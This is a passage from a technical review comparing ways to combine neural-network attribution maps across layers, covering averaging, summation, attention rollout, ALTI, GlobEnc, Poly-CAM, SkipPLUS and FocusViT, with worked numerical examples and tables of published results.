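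Each remedy can also fail. The formula for the total uses absolute values because positive and negative scores can cancel. Without them, a layer with scores of 5, −4.9 and 0 has a total of 0.1, and dividing by it gives 50, −49 and 0, which would outweigh the scores from every other layer. Min-max scaling turns the nearly uniform scores 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 into 1, 0 and 0, so a layer that barely distinguishes the tokens counts as much as one that separates them clearly. Ranks have the same weakness, which matters for attention weights because they were nearly uniform in the upper layers of Abnar and Zuidema's model.

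The maximum suits cases where each layer detects something different and one strong score is enough. It is also the rule most sensitive to noise. If an unimportant token has a 5% chance of a spuriously high score at each of 12 independent layers, it has a 46% chance of getting at least one such score.

Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, tested a rule that penalises disagreement by dividing each part's mean score by the standard deviation of its scores plus a small constant. They used it to combine different attribution methods, but the same formula works for layers. In the example, once each layer's scores are divided by their total, the rule gives A 1.71, B 1.43 and C 1.48, so A comes first. A token with tiny but identical scores at every layer would score even higher, because its standard deviation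 is zero. Influence scores can also be combined by rank or by vote, which a later section covers.

### When averaging reduces error

Suppose that each layer's score for a token equals the true score plus an error. If every error has mean zero and variance v, and any two layers' errors have correlation r, then the mean over L layers has variance

(1/L²) · (L·v + L(L − 1)·r·v) = v · (r + (1 − r)/L)

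With v = 1, r = 0.5 and 12 layers, this is 0.5 + 0.5/12 = 0.54, so averaging removes almost half of the variance. If the errors were independent, averaging the same 12 layers would reduce it to 0.08. With r = 0.5, the variance can't fall below 0.5 however many layers are averaged, because all the layers share that part of the error. Averaging just three layers reduces the variance to 0.67, which is most of the possible reduction.

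Errors in neighbouring layers are probably correlated, because their gradients pass through almost the same later computation. The strength of this correlation is hard to measure. The correlation between two layers' scores is easy to compute, but it differs from the correlation between their errors, because two layers may agree when both are right.

The formula also leaves out bias, meaning an error that doesn't average to zero. If one of the 12 layers has a bias of 6, the mean has a bias of 0.5, which adds 0.25 to its expected squared error. If six layers each have a bias of 3 in the same direction, the mean has a bias of 1.5 and its expected squared error is 0.54 + 2.25 = 2.79, much worse than the 1 expected from a single unbiased layer.

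Decker and colleagues prove a related result for metrics that take the squared distance between an attribution, or a quantity computed from it, and a target. For weights that are not negative and add up to one,

error of the combination = weighted average of the separate errors − diversity

where diversity is the weighted average squared distance between the separate attributions and the combined one, measured in the same way. Take two layers that score a token 2 and 7 when the true score is 6. Their squared errors are 16 and 1, with an average of 8.5. Their mean is 4.5, and each layer is 2.5 away from it, so the diversity is 6.25 and the squared error of the mean is 8.5 − 6.25 = 2.25.

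The combination is therefore never worse than the average of its members, but it can be worse than the best one, as it is here. Decker and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured how much attributions changed after a slight change to the image, where lower scores are better. On the image classifier VGG16, seven gradient-based methods had an average score of 0.81. The unweighted mean of their attributions scored 0.596, but the best single method scored 0.515. On four of the five networks tested, the best single method was more stable than the mean of all seven. Averaging layers may likewise be worse than using the best layer, if that layer can be reliably identified.

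### Adding parts that do not overlap

Sarpong and Commey define completeness to mean that the scores add up to the difference between the model's prediction and its prediction for the reference input. Integrated Gradients has this property, and keeps it at a hidden layer if the reference input produces the reference activations. Each layer's scores then add up to the same difference.

Adding complete attributions across layers counts the same effect more than once. If the output rises by 0.8 and the map for each of 12 layers divides that 0.8 among the tokens, the maps sum to 9.6, because each accounts for the same rise, computed at a different depth. Dividing by 12 restores the right total, so the mean is the natural rule for complete attributions.

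Double counting can also change the ranking when the maps cover different amounts of the computation. Suppose a map at layer 6 covers everything computed after that layer and gives two tokens scores of 0.5 and 0.3. A second map covers only layer 7's own contribution and gives them 0 and 0.2. The first map's 0.3 already includes that 0.2, so adding the maps counts it twice. Both tokens then score 0.5, even though the first map ranks the first token higher.

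Adding is right when the layers' contributions split the output between them. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, found such a split for networks built from linear steps and ReLU. Each unit in such a network usually adds a constant, called its bias (not the bias of an estimate), to its weighted inputs. With b for all these constants, the output is exactly

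f(x) = ∇ₓf · x + ∇_b f · b

The first term is gradient times input. The second multiplies each bias by the gradient of the output with respect to that bias, and one can group these products by layer.

For example, the single-input network f(x) = 2·ReLU(3x − 1) + 0.5 outputs 2 × 2 + 0.5 = 4.5 at x = 1. The gradient with respect to x is 6, so the input contributes 6 × 1 = 6. The inner bias of −1 has a gradient of 2, so it contributes 2 × (−1) = −2, and the outer bias contributes 0.5. The three contributions add up to 4.5, with nothing counted twice. For other nonlinear functions, Srinivas and Fleuret treat whatever the gradient doesn't account for as an extra bias. They also count the running averages in batch normalization as biases, and observed that these are often much larger than the network's explicit ones.

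In a convolutional network, a bias acts at every cell of a feature map, so its contributions form a map that one can enlarge to the size of the image. FullGrad, their method for drawing a heat map, adds these maps to the input's own:

S = ψ(∇ₓf ⊙ x) + Σₗ Σ_c ψ(f_b(l, c))

Here ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and f_b(l, c) is the bias contribution of feature map c at layer l. The function ψ takes absolute values, rescales each map to the range 0 to 1, and enlarges it.

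The heat map therefore loses the exact split. With absolute values, the −2 in the example would count as positive evidence. After rescaling, a feature map that barely affects the output can add as much to the picture as a decisive one, and layers with more feature maps have more influence on the result. The biases of fully connected layers have no location, so FullGrad leaves them out. Srinivas and Fleuret describe the map as approximate and chose ψ because it produced the sharpest pictures and did well on common image tests. On a different test, which erased pixels to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3, the map worked better without the absolute values and rescaling.

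They also prove that no map with one score per input can have every property one might want. A linear model with D inputs has D weights and a constant, so D scores cannot capture all of it. Their full set of contributions avoids this problem because it also includes scores for the biases.

In the FullGrad paper's VGG-16 examples, no single layer's bias map marks out the object well, but the sum of the maps does, judged by eye. In a numerical test on ImageNet, blacking out the lowest-scored pixels changed the output least when the pixels were picked using FullGrad's scores. In another test, removing the highest-scored pixels from a set of small images and retraining the classifier lowered accuracy most with FullGrad's scores. The competitors included Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, which differ from FullGrad in more than the number of layers, so the tests don't isolate the benefit of adding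 layers.

### Multiplying attention along the network

Attention weights describe how one layer mixes the positions of the layer below, so neither adding nor averaging fits them well. Attention rollout, the method of Abnar and Zuidema, instead multiplies the shares along each path, as described earlier. In matrix form, row i of Aₗ holds the attention weights of position i at layer l, averaged over heads, and the identity matrix I stands for the skip connection:

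Âₗ = ½Aₗ + ½I

R = Â_L · … · Â₂ · Â₁

Row i of R holds the estimated share of each input token in position i after the last layer. For a classifier, the explanation uses the row for the classification position.

Suppose there are two tokens and two layers, and the model predicts from position 1. The rows of attention are (0.2, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.4) in layer 1, and (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1) in layer 2. After mixing in the identity, layer 1 has rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.7), and the first row of layer 2 is (0.75, 0.25). Rollout then gives

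token 1: 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.525

token 2: 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.475

The other ways of reading position 1 give different answers.

| Rule | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mean of the layers | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Product without the identity | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Mean with the identity | 0.675 | 0.325 |
| Rollout | 0.525 | 0.475 |

Token 1 ranks first because of the identity matrix, not the multiplication. Both the mean and the product put token 1 first when the identity is included and token 2 first when it is left out. In the product, token 1 moves ahead once the skip connection's share passes about 0.46. Rollout's share of 0.5 is an assumption, but the real share varies by layer and position, and measurements on BERT suggest that its layers preserve each token's content more than they mix it.

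Rollout also assumes that tokens combine linearly, that all heads matter equally, and that an attention weight measures how much content moves. It still worked well on the small model that predicts whether a verb is singular or plural. Abnar and Zuidema found that rollout through all six layers had a correlation of 0.71 with blank-out scores, compared with 0.29 for the last layer's attention. But the first layer's attention alone reached 0.69, so rollout barely improved on the best single layer. With input gradients as the reference, the two were again almost equal, at 0.54 and 0.53.

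Their second rule, attention flow, treats the entries of Âₗ as pipe capacities and computes the largest flow from a position down to each token. A path carries only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, token 1 can receive min(0.75, 0.6) + min(0.25, 0.3) = 0.85 and token 2 can receive 0.65. Unlike shares, these values need not add up to one. Flow correlated slightly better with input gradients, at 0.61, but the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens. According to *AtMan* (2023), this is too much computation for large language models.

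Repeated multiplication has a side effect. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* measures it with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total difference between any two rows of a matrix:

κ(P) = ½ · max over i, k of Σⱼ |Pᵢⱼ − Pₖⱼ|

The coefficient of a product is at most the product of the coefficients. In the example, both layers have a coefficient of 0.3 after mixing in the identity. The second row of R is (0.435, 0.565), so R has a coefficient of 0.09. Ten such layers would bring it below 0.00001. The scores might still differ between tokens, but they would be practically the same whichever position was being explained.

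Real networks may contract more slowly than this. In transformers trained to predict age from blood measurements, the rows became more alike with depth. The resulting ranking of variables agreed with a gradient-based approximation of SHAP, another attribution method, on some of the top variables, but the overall agreement was weak.

Rollout is harder to apply to language models that generate text, because each position can attend only to earlier ones. Abnar and Zuidema warned that this would bias rollout towards the first tokens and recommended correcting for it. *AtMan* reports that rollout, when adapted to such a model, instead produced large artefacts on the last two image patches. On questions about a text passage, rollout's average precision was 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method, which changes the attention to parts of the input and observes how the output changes.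 These scores measure agreement with human annotations, so they are evidence about plausibility.

### Weighting attention by gradients

Rollout never uses the model's output, so it gives the same map for "cat" as for "dog". It also cannot distinguish a token that supports a class from one that counts against it. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, keep the product but weight each layer's matrix by its effect on the chosen class:

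Āₗ = I + mean over heads of (∇Aₗ ⊙ Rₗ)⁺

C = Ā_L · … · Ā₂ · Ā₁

Here ∇Aₗ is the gradient of the class score with respect to the attention weights, Rₗ is the relevance that a form of relevance propagation assigns to them, and the plus sign sets negative values to zero. *Inspecting Explainability of Transformer Models with Additional Statistical Information* (2023) describes a later version that replaces Rₗ with the attention weights. In that version, if a head has attention weights of 0.2 and 0.8 and gradients of 1 and −0.5, the products are 0.2 and −0.4, which become 0.2 and 0. The token with most of the attention gets a value of zero from that head because attending to it lowered the class score.

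The gradient captures much of what rollout leaves out. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) points out that it covers all later processing, including the nonlinear steps and the final classifier. However, gradients are a weak guide to the effect of removing a token. How to treat signs is a separate choice. Setting negative values to zero removes evidence against the class, so a token that suppresses the prediction looks irrelevant. The 2026 paper tries both the signed gradient and its absolute value, using the latter to try to remove the classifier's influence and show only the model's attention behaviour.

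Chefer and colleagues also had to stop relevance from exploding at skip connections. Suppose one branch contributes 100 and the other −99, for an output of 1. Standard propagation assigns the branches relevance of 100 and −99, and such values grow quickly over many layers. Chefer and colleagues' normalization splits the incoming relevance in proportion to the absolute sizes of the contributions, which gives about 0.503 and 0.497. The total relevance stays at 1 in every layer, but the second branch gets positive relevance even though it reduced the output. Because the total is constant, adding the relevance maps of 12 layers would count the same unit of relevance 12 times, which is a good reason not to combine them by a plain sum.

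### Better estimates of what each layer mixes

Another way to improve rollout is to keep the product but replace the attention weights with a better measure of mixing. At each position, the attention block sums one transformed vector per input position. Each vector is scaled by its attention weight, so its length measures how much that input position adds.

*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) builds each layer's matrix from these lengths. It includes the skip connection and both normalization steps, but not the direct effect of the feed-forward network, because that network is nonlinear and its output doesn't split into one part per token. It then multiplies the matrices as in rollout. Only the matrices differ from rollout, so the experiment shows how much their contents matter. The table gives the rank correlation with gradient times input for BERT on film reviews (SST-2),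 on whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and on hate speech (HateXplain).

| Matrix for each layer | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Attention weights, fixed skip share of one half (rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, estimated skip share | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vector lengths | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Vector lengths, fixed skip share of one half | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
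| Vector lengths, actual skip connection | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, plus first normalization | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same, plus both normalizations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

With the same rule for combining layers, the correlation on SST-2 ranges from −0.24 to 0.77. Adding a correct detail can make the result much worse, apparently because the first normalization distorts the shares unless the second is included to offset it. The reference is also an attribution, so the table measures agreement with a gradient method rather than faithfulness directly.

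*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* argues that length is not enough, because a long vector may point away from the sum. Its method, ALTI, measures how close each transformed vector Tᵢ(xⱼ) is to the block's output yᵢ:

cᵢⱼ = max(0, ‖yᵢ‖ − ‖yᵢ − Tᵢ(xⱼ)‖) / (the same quantity summed over all j)

The double bars stand for the sum of absolute values. These models often have a few dimensions with extreme values, and using this sum limits their influence. ALTI multiplies the resulting matrices from the last layer to the first, as in rollout.

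If two tokens contribute (4, 0) and (−1, 1), the output is (3, 1), which has an L1 norm of 4. The first vector's L1 distance from the output is 1 + 1 = 2, so it scores 4 − 2 = 2. The second vector's distance is 4, so it scores 0, and ALTI gives the first token all the credit. Using the vectors' Euclidean lengths, 4 and 1.41, would have given the second token 26%, although it mostly pulled the output in the opposite direction.

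ALTI's evaluation used comprehensiveness (higher is better) and sufficiency (lower is better). These are some results for BERT, with Integrated Gradients computed at the input.

| Method | SST-2, compr. | SST-2, suff. | IMDB, compr. | IMDB, suff. | Verb number, compr. | Verb number, suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.270 | 0.090 | 0.185 | 0.108 | 0.292 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.125 | 0.207 | 0.117 | 0.251 | 0.178 |
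| Integrated Gradients | 0.223 | 0.084 | 0.214 | 0.060 | 0.315 | 0.171 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.044 | 0.308 | 0.031 | 0.372 | 0.088 |

Rollout combines all the layers by multiplying their matrices, yet it does far worse than a gradient method that uses only the input. ALTI combines them the same way and does best. The methods ranked similarly on two other models, so the quality of each layer's matrix seems to matter more than whether every layer is used. Multiplying the matrices also carries over the errors in each one, which is one reason to consider skipping some layers, an option covered in the direct comparisons.

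Like rollout, ALTI and GlobEnc estimate how much of each token's content reaches the final position, regardless of which class is being explained. That may be enough for sentiment classification, where the words that reach the classification position tend to decide the answer. But these estimates would not explain why a model's output favored one class over another.

### Learned layer weights

All the rules so far fix the weight of each layer in advance or derive it from the network's computation. One can also learn it. Vessio (2025), in *LAYA*, replaces a network's output head with one that reads every layer:

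h = Σₗ αₗ(x) · gₗ(hₗ)

The functions gₗ bring the layers' vectors to a common size. A small network computes the weights αₗ(x), which are positive, add up to one and differ from input to input. The model classifies from h and learns the weights along with the classifier.

LAYA's weights score whole layers and don't show which pixels mattered, and LAYA doesn't turn them into a heat map. They could be used to weight each layer's attribution, as in Σₗ αₗ(x)·sₗ(i), but a layer that is useful for classification doesn't necessarily have a faithful map. A low weight also doesn't show that a layer did little, because later layers build on its output. The method requires training a new output head, so it explains the new model, not the original.

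Vessio tested the weights by masking each layer's vector in turn and measuring how much the model's confidence dropped. Faithfulness here is the rank correlation between the layer scores and these drops. The fixed weights in the table are also learned, but they are the same for every input.

| Layer scores | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Artworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Fixed weights | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
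| LAYA | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.43 |

LAYA's weights are far better than random, but both gradient methods beat them on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, even the fixed weights did better. Correlations were high on the first two datasets, but those networks had only three layers to rank. On the artworks, where the network had 12 layers, no method's correlation reached 0.5. Masking LAYA's top-ranked layer there lowered confidence by 0.579, compared with 0.573 for gradient times activation, so LAYA was slightly better at identifying the single most important layer.

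LAYA's main benefit on the artworks was higher accuracy. With the rest of the network frozen, it reached 79.7%, compared with 66.5% for a head that read only the last layer. Joining the layers' vectors end to end reached 81.7%, but this method produces no layer weights.

Decker and colleagues learn weights without changing the model. For each prediction, they choose non-negative weights that add up to one and minimise an error measure, such as the squared difference between the output change the attribution predicts and the actual change when parts of the input are altered. This is a quadratic problem with a single best value, which standard software finds quickly. They have to estimate the error from a limited number of altered inputs. The guaranteed upper limit on the gap between the resulting weights and the best possible ones shrinks with the square root of that number, so halving the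 limit takes four times as many inputs.

The result depends heavily on which measure the weights are fitted to. On VGG16, weights fitted for stability under small changes scored 0.424 on that measure, where lower is better, compared with 0.596 for the plain mean. They also scored better than each individual method. Weights fitted for faithfulness scored 0.644 on the stability measure, worse than the plain mean.

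## One layer, all layers or some layers: direct comparisons

Whether a combination of layers appears better than a single layer depends on which single layer it is compared with. Studies usually use the last layer, because it is the default for methods such as Grad-CAM. The best layer in a sweep is a fairer baseline, since anyone who computes attributions at every layer in order to combine them could also score each layer separately. As in a layer sweep, the attribution method should also stay the same across the comparison. Few studies meet both conditions, and in those that do, combining layers has little or no advantage.

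### Refining the last layer's map with earlier ones

Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022), in *POLY-CAM*, use the finer maps of earlier layers only to sharpen the last layer's coarse map. Their method works backwards through five layers, one for each resolution in the network:

P_L = M_L

Pₗ = N(Mₗ) ⊙ U(Pₗ₊₁)

Here Mₗ is the map for layer l, made by combining the layer's feature maps as Grad-CAM does. U enlarges the map from the next layer to the resolution of layer l. N divides each value of Mₗ by the average of its block, the group of cells that one cell of the coarser map covers.

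For example, one row of the last layer's map might have two cells, 0.8 on the object and 0.2 on the background. Enlarged without smoothing, the row becomes 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2. The earlier layer's map might have values of 1, 3, 10 and 30 because that layer responds strongly to a sharp edge in the background. Plain multiplication gives 0.8, 2.4, 2 and 6, which moves most of the credit to the background. N divides the earlier map's values by their block averages, 2 and 20, to give 0.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The product is then 0.4, 1.2, 0.1 and 0.3. The object still gets 80% of the credit, and the earlier layer only affects how credit is distributed within each block. When Englebert and colleagues left out this normalization, the maps shrank to a few high-contrast details, such as eyes and beaks, and sometimes highlighted objects of other classes, such as a diver next to a shark.

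The weights of the feature maps come from masking, not from gradients. Each feature map is enlarged to the size of the image and used as a mask. The network classifies the image once with only the region the map highlights visible and once with that region hidden. If the class has a probability of 0.9 on the full image, 0.5 with only the region visible and 0.3 with the region hidden, the weight is 0.9 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 1.1. This takes a lot of computation, because the five layers of VGG16 have 1,472 feature maps and one explanation therefore needs 2,944 masked passes, compared with 1,024 for the last layer alone.

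Englebert and colleagues scored the method on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, replacing removed pixels with a blurred copy of the image. Their summary score is insertion minus deletion, so higher is better. They also scored each of the five layers on its own with the same weights, which makes this one of the cleaner comparisons. In the table, each combined score covers that row's layer and all later layers.

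| Layer | VGG16, isolated | VGG16, combined | ResNet50, isolated | ResNet50, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth (last) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Fourth | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Third | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Second | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| First | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.39 |

On VGG16, the last layer is also the best single layer, and combining all layers improves on it by 0.04. Adding only the fourth layer gives three quarters of that gain.

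On ResNet50, the combination and the fourth layer alone both score 0.39, which is 0.06 above the last layer. Moving back one layer therefore gives the same gain as combining layers. The combination has the better insertion score (0.67 against 0.65), and the fourth layer has the better deletion score (0.26 against 0.28).

Adding the fourth layer to the combination on ResNet50 doesn't help at all, even though that layer scores much better than the fifth by itself. The normalization probably explains this. It preserves how the last layer divides credit between blocks, so if the fourth layer is better because it ranks the blocks differently, the combination loses that information. The normalization does help when the last layer is good and the earlier ones are noisy.

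Englebert and colleagues repeated the test with two simpler sets of weights, one using only the visible region and one using only the hidden region. The full combination beat the best single layer by 0.01 and 0.04 on VGG16 and by 0.01 and 0.03 on ResNet50. Across the six comparisons, the gain over the best layer ranges from 0 to 0.04. These are averages rounded to two decimals and reported without error bars, so the smallest differences mean little.

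The input is also a single layer, and by deletion alone it easily beats the combination of layers. Integrated Gradients at the input had deletion scores of 0.10 on VGG16 and 0.16 on ResNet50, against 0.15 and 0.28 for the combination (lower is better). It trails on the summary score because its insertion scores were much worse (0.41 against 0.61 on VGG16).

### The claim that fusing layers does harm

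In *CAMERAS*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021) argue against combining layers because layers near the input are insensitive to the class, choosing which layers to combine is a combinatorial search, and fusing several layers can often make a map worse. The number of combinations does grow quickly, from 31 non-empty subsets for five layers to more than 16 million for 24.

CAMERAS gets a finer map from the last convolutional layer alone. In ResNet that layer has 7 × 7 cells for an image of 224 × 224 pixels, so 99.9% of the values in a map enlarged to the image's size are interpolated. CAMERAS enlarges the image in steps, up to about 1,000 pixels a side, and runs the network on each version. If the predicted class stays the same, it takes the last layer's activations and gradients, resizes them to the original image and averages them over all the versions. It then multiplies the averaged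 activations by the averaged gradients, cell by cell. At 1,000 pixels the last layer has roughly 31 × 31 cells, so the average contains detail that a single pass can't provide. Resolution is one of the main reasons for using earlier layers, but CAMERAS increases it without them.

For evidence of the harm, Jalwana and colleagues rely on earlier work by Rebuffi and colleagues on gradient-based saliency methods. They cite the same work for the finding that layers near the input learn features that don't distinguish classes. Their own main experiments don't test fusion because they use only the last convolutional layer.

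The harm is plausible for rules that give early layers full weight, as in the background-edge example. In the Poly-CAM tests, the first layer also scored lowest on both networks when used alone.

These results don't contradict the success of Poly-CAM, because Poly-CAM uses a different rule, with a normalization that stops early layers from moving credit between blocks. Still, the claim's "often" may be too strong. Englebert and colleagues also scored two other methods that combine layers, Zoom-CAM and Layer-CAM, which weight every cell by its own gradient. Both beat Grad-CAM on VGG16 (0.46 and 0.44 against 0.40). On ResNet50, Zoom-CAM was slightly ahead (0.37 against 0.35) and Layer-CAM tied. None of the three combinations did worse than Grad-CAM, the usual single-layer method, though Zoom-CAM and Layer-CAM also differ from it in their weights.

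The two papers also rely on different measures. A headline result for CAMERAS is an error reduction of up to 27.5% in the pointing game, which checks whether the highest point of a map falls on the labelled object. This tests plausibility and depends on one pixel. A map that combines layers could rank the pixels well enough for a good deletion score and still have its highest point off the object. Englebert and colleagues did not include CAMERAS in their comparison, so we don't know whether its finer single-layer map would have matched Poly-CAM on insertion and deletion.

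### Adding attributions over the later layers

Vision transformers cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. Their earlier layers have no higher resolution than later ones, so any benefit from combining layers must have another source. *SkipPLUS* (Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that attention rollout and related methods did worse on these models than the best methods designed for images.

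They attribute part of the failure to multiplication, because a product of many small shares tends towards zero. Setting negative contributions to zero makes this worse. ALTI, which did best on BERT among the methods compared earlier, produced maps that were almost all zeros on one vision transformer and scored below random, though it was competitive on another. GlobEnc's scores vanished on the second model but not on the first. It is hard to recommend a rule as a default when it can fail this badly on a new model.

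Mehri and colleagues replace the product with a sum, which they call PLUS (progressive layer unification through summation). It works with any attribution method A:

1. Run the model on the image and keep the activations xₗ that enter each layer l.
2. Treat the rest of the network from layer l onwards, fₗ, as a model in its own right with xₗ as its input.
3. Compute the attribution A(fₗ)(xₗ), which gives one score per position.
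4. Repeat this for every layer and add up the scores.

SkipPLUS does the same but leaves out the first half of the layers:

SkipPLUS = Σ A(fₗ)(xₗ), for l from m to L − 1, with m = ⌈L/2⌉

Layers count from zero, so in a 12-layer model SkipPLUS sums layers 6 to 11. Suppose a four-layer model gives patch A scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 and patch B scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. PLUS adds all four scores, which gives 1.4 for A and 1.9 for B. SkipPLUS adds only the last two, which gives 1.1 for A and 0.5 for B. The cut-off alone reverses the ranking, so the choice of cut-off needs a justification.

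The justification for starting at a later layer is that early starting points give noisy maps. DecompX splits the vectors inside the model into parts from each token and carries the split through to the class score. Mehri and colleagues found that its maps were noisy when it started from the first layers and much cleaner when it started later. Rao and colleagues similarly found noise in gradient maps near the input of convolutional networks. A later start leaves fewer steps in which errors can build up.

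Mehri and colleagues add the maps without rescaling them. Layer-CAM scales up the maps of early layers so that they count as much as the later ones, but in a vision transformer that would amplify the noise. However, adding unscaled maps brings back the double counting described earlier. With FullGrad, for example, PLUS would count a bias in the last of 12 layers 12 times and one in the first layer once. They therefore wrote a separate version that counts each bias once. For other methods they accept the overlap, which in effect gives the later layers more weight.

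The sum also credits each position's score to the patch in the same place, but some positions in later layers may hardly represent their own patch. *FocusViT*, discussed below, cites evidence that vision transformers use certain tokens to store information about the whole image, and that these tokens often dominate attributions. The tests of SkipPLUS remove real patches from the input, so they would penalize severe errors of this kind.

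Mehri and colleagues ran their tests on three models. The 24-layer EVA Large and a 12-layer ViT Base classified 5,000 ImageNet photographs, and another ViT Base classified 2,000 bone X-rays as normal or abnormal. The researchers removed patches instead of painting over them, which is possible because these models can process any subset of the tokens. They measured how deleting and inserting patches changed accuracy and the probability of the class. For the photographs, they also compared the maps with outlines of the objects.

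DecompX with SkipPLUS beat the original DecompX by a wide margin and came first on every measure except insertion on EVA Large, where it was close to the winner, a variant of gradient times activation summed over all layers. Random scores did well on insertion because vision transformers classify correctly from a random subset of patches, so insertion only weakly separates good maps from bad ones here. Deletion clearly separated the random scores from good maps.

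The sum over later layers wasn't the best choice for every method. The final comparison uses the version of each method that did best:

| Best version | Methods |
|---|---|
| Sum over the second half | DecompX, ALTI, raw attention, plain gradient, gradient times activation, FullGrad, one variant of Grad-CAM |
| Sum over all layers | GlobEnc, attention gradients, gradient times activation weighted by attention |
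| No summation | Grad-CAM, AttCAM (a variant that uses attention) |

Grad-CAM's place in the last row is consistent with the layer sweeps in convolutional networks, since adding layers where a method works badly doesn't improve it. GenAtt, a later version of Chefer and colleagues' gradient-weighted product, also did no better when sums replaced the product, and no worse. According to Mehri and colleagues, summation seldom does much harm when it doesn't help.

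They also tried other cut-offs, dropping more and more of the early layers, and found that the first and middle layers were the two natural starting points. They therefore chose the middle layer empirically, using the same three models on which they report results.

The single-layer baseline is also weak because the original DecompX starts at the input, the noisiest place to start. Mehri and colleagues note that starting later can improve it significantly, but that the best starting layer is hard to choose. They report scores for sums with different starting points, but not for DecompX started only at a later layer, such as layer 8. The results therefore support summing over the second half of the layers rather than starting at the input and, for most of these methods, rather than summing over all layers. They don't establish that the sum beats a well-chosen single layer, though the sum may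 be more practical because it doesn't require finding that layer.

### Choosing the cut-off on validation data

A fixed cut-off at the middle can't suit every model. *FocusViT* (Ali, Raza and colleagues, 2026) still adds up only the later layers but uses validation data to choose where to start. This also avoids the search through millions of subsets, because a 12-layer model has only 12 possible starting points.

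For each head h, they weight the attention A_h by its gradients, as GenAtt does:

C_h = ReLU(A_h ⊙ ∇A_h)

The weight w_h is head h's share of the total absolute gradient across all heads, so two heads with totals of 3 and 1 get weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The map for layer l is Cₗ = Σ_h w_h C_h, and the explanation is the sum of the maps from a starting layer m* to the last layer. To find m*, one computes the explanation for each possible starting layer on a validation set and keeps the layer with the best insertion or deletion score.

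The sign of the gradient matters to anyone who reimplements the formula. Ali and colleagues define ∇A_h as the gradient of the loss. With the usual cross-entropy loss, attention that supports the correct class has a negative gradient, so the ReLU would remove it and keep the attention that counts against the class. Elsewhere they describe the gradients as sensitivity to the class scores. Gradients of the class scores have the opposite sign and would make the formula work as intended.

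The experiments used a ViT Base model and five image datasets. The table reports faithfulness correlation, which measures how closely the total attribution of randomly chosen parts of the image correlates with the change in output when those parts are altered. Higher values are better.

| Dataset | Grad-CAM | Relevance propagation | Attention rollout | FocusViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 0.029 | 0.032 | 0.022 | 0.035 |
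| Dogs | 0 | 0.023 | 0 | 0.034 |
| Indoor scenes | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.046 | 0.050 |
| Caltech-101 | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.156 |
| Pets | 0.020 | 0.006 | 0.024 | 0.064 |

FocusViT comes first on all five, but every correlation is close to zero. Its lead on flowers and indoor scenes is at most 0.004, and without error bars, leads that small could easily be noise. Its lead on Caltech-101 is much larger. The scores of exactly zero on the dog photographs look odd and may reflect a problem with those runs.

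These comparisons don't isolate the effect of skipping layers. Rollout differs from FocusViT in three ways: it uses all the layers, multiplies instead of adding, and ignores gradients. FocusViT's lead could come from any combination of them. The accepted version of the paper gives no scores for the same gradient-weighted maps summed over all 12 layers, or for SkipPLUS, although Ali and colleagues present their cut-off as an improvement on the midpoint rule. A simple experiment would keep each layer's maps fixed and compare the last layer, the best layer, all layers, the second half and the chosen range on images that weren't used to make the choice.

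If the search allows the range to start at the first layer, "all layers" is one of the candidates, so the chosen range can't score worse than all layers on the validation set. It could still score worse on new images. Choosing the cut-off by validation is reasonable, but no one has yet published a measurement of its advantage over using every layer.

### Agreement between a surrogate and the model

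*Cluster Paths* (Kroeger and Bindschaedler, 2025) reports that its explanations agree with the model 71% of the time when they use only the final layer and 81% when they use the full path through the network. This difference seems to strongly support using many layers, but agreement with the model is a different measure from a deletion score.

The method runs training images through a network and sorts the activations at each selected layer into a few clusters. A new image then gets the number of its nearest cluster at each layer, and this sequence, for example 2 → 5 → 1, is its cluster path. People can look at the images that share a path and try to work out what they have in common. In one test, Kroeger and Bindschaedler added coloured patches to pictures of cats and dogs, and the network learned to tell the animals apart by patch colour. The paths separated the images almost entirely by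 that colour.

To measure faithfulness, they train a random forest to predict the network's output from the path alone. The score is the share of images for which the forest's prediction matches the network's. The main test uses a convolutional network that sorts celebrity photographs into five hair categories.

| Information given to the surrogate | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|
| Final layer only, 5 clusters | 71% |
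| Intermediate layers only | 78% |
| Full path, 5 clusters in the final layer | 81% |
| Full path, 10 clusters in the final layer | 88% |
| Full path, 15 clusters in the final layer | About 90% |

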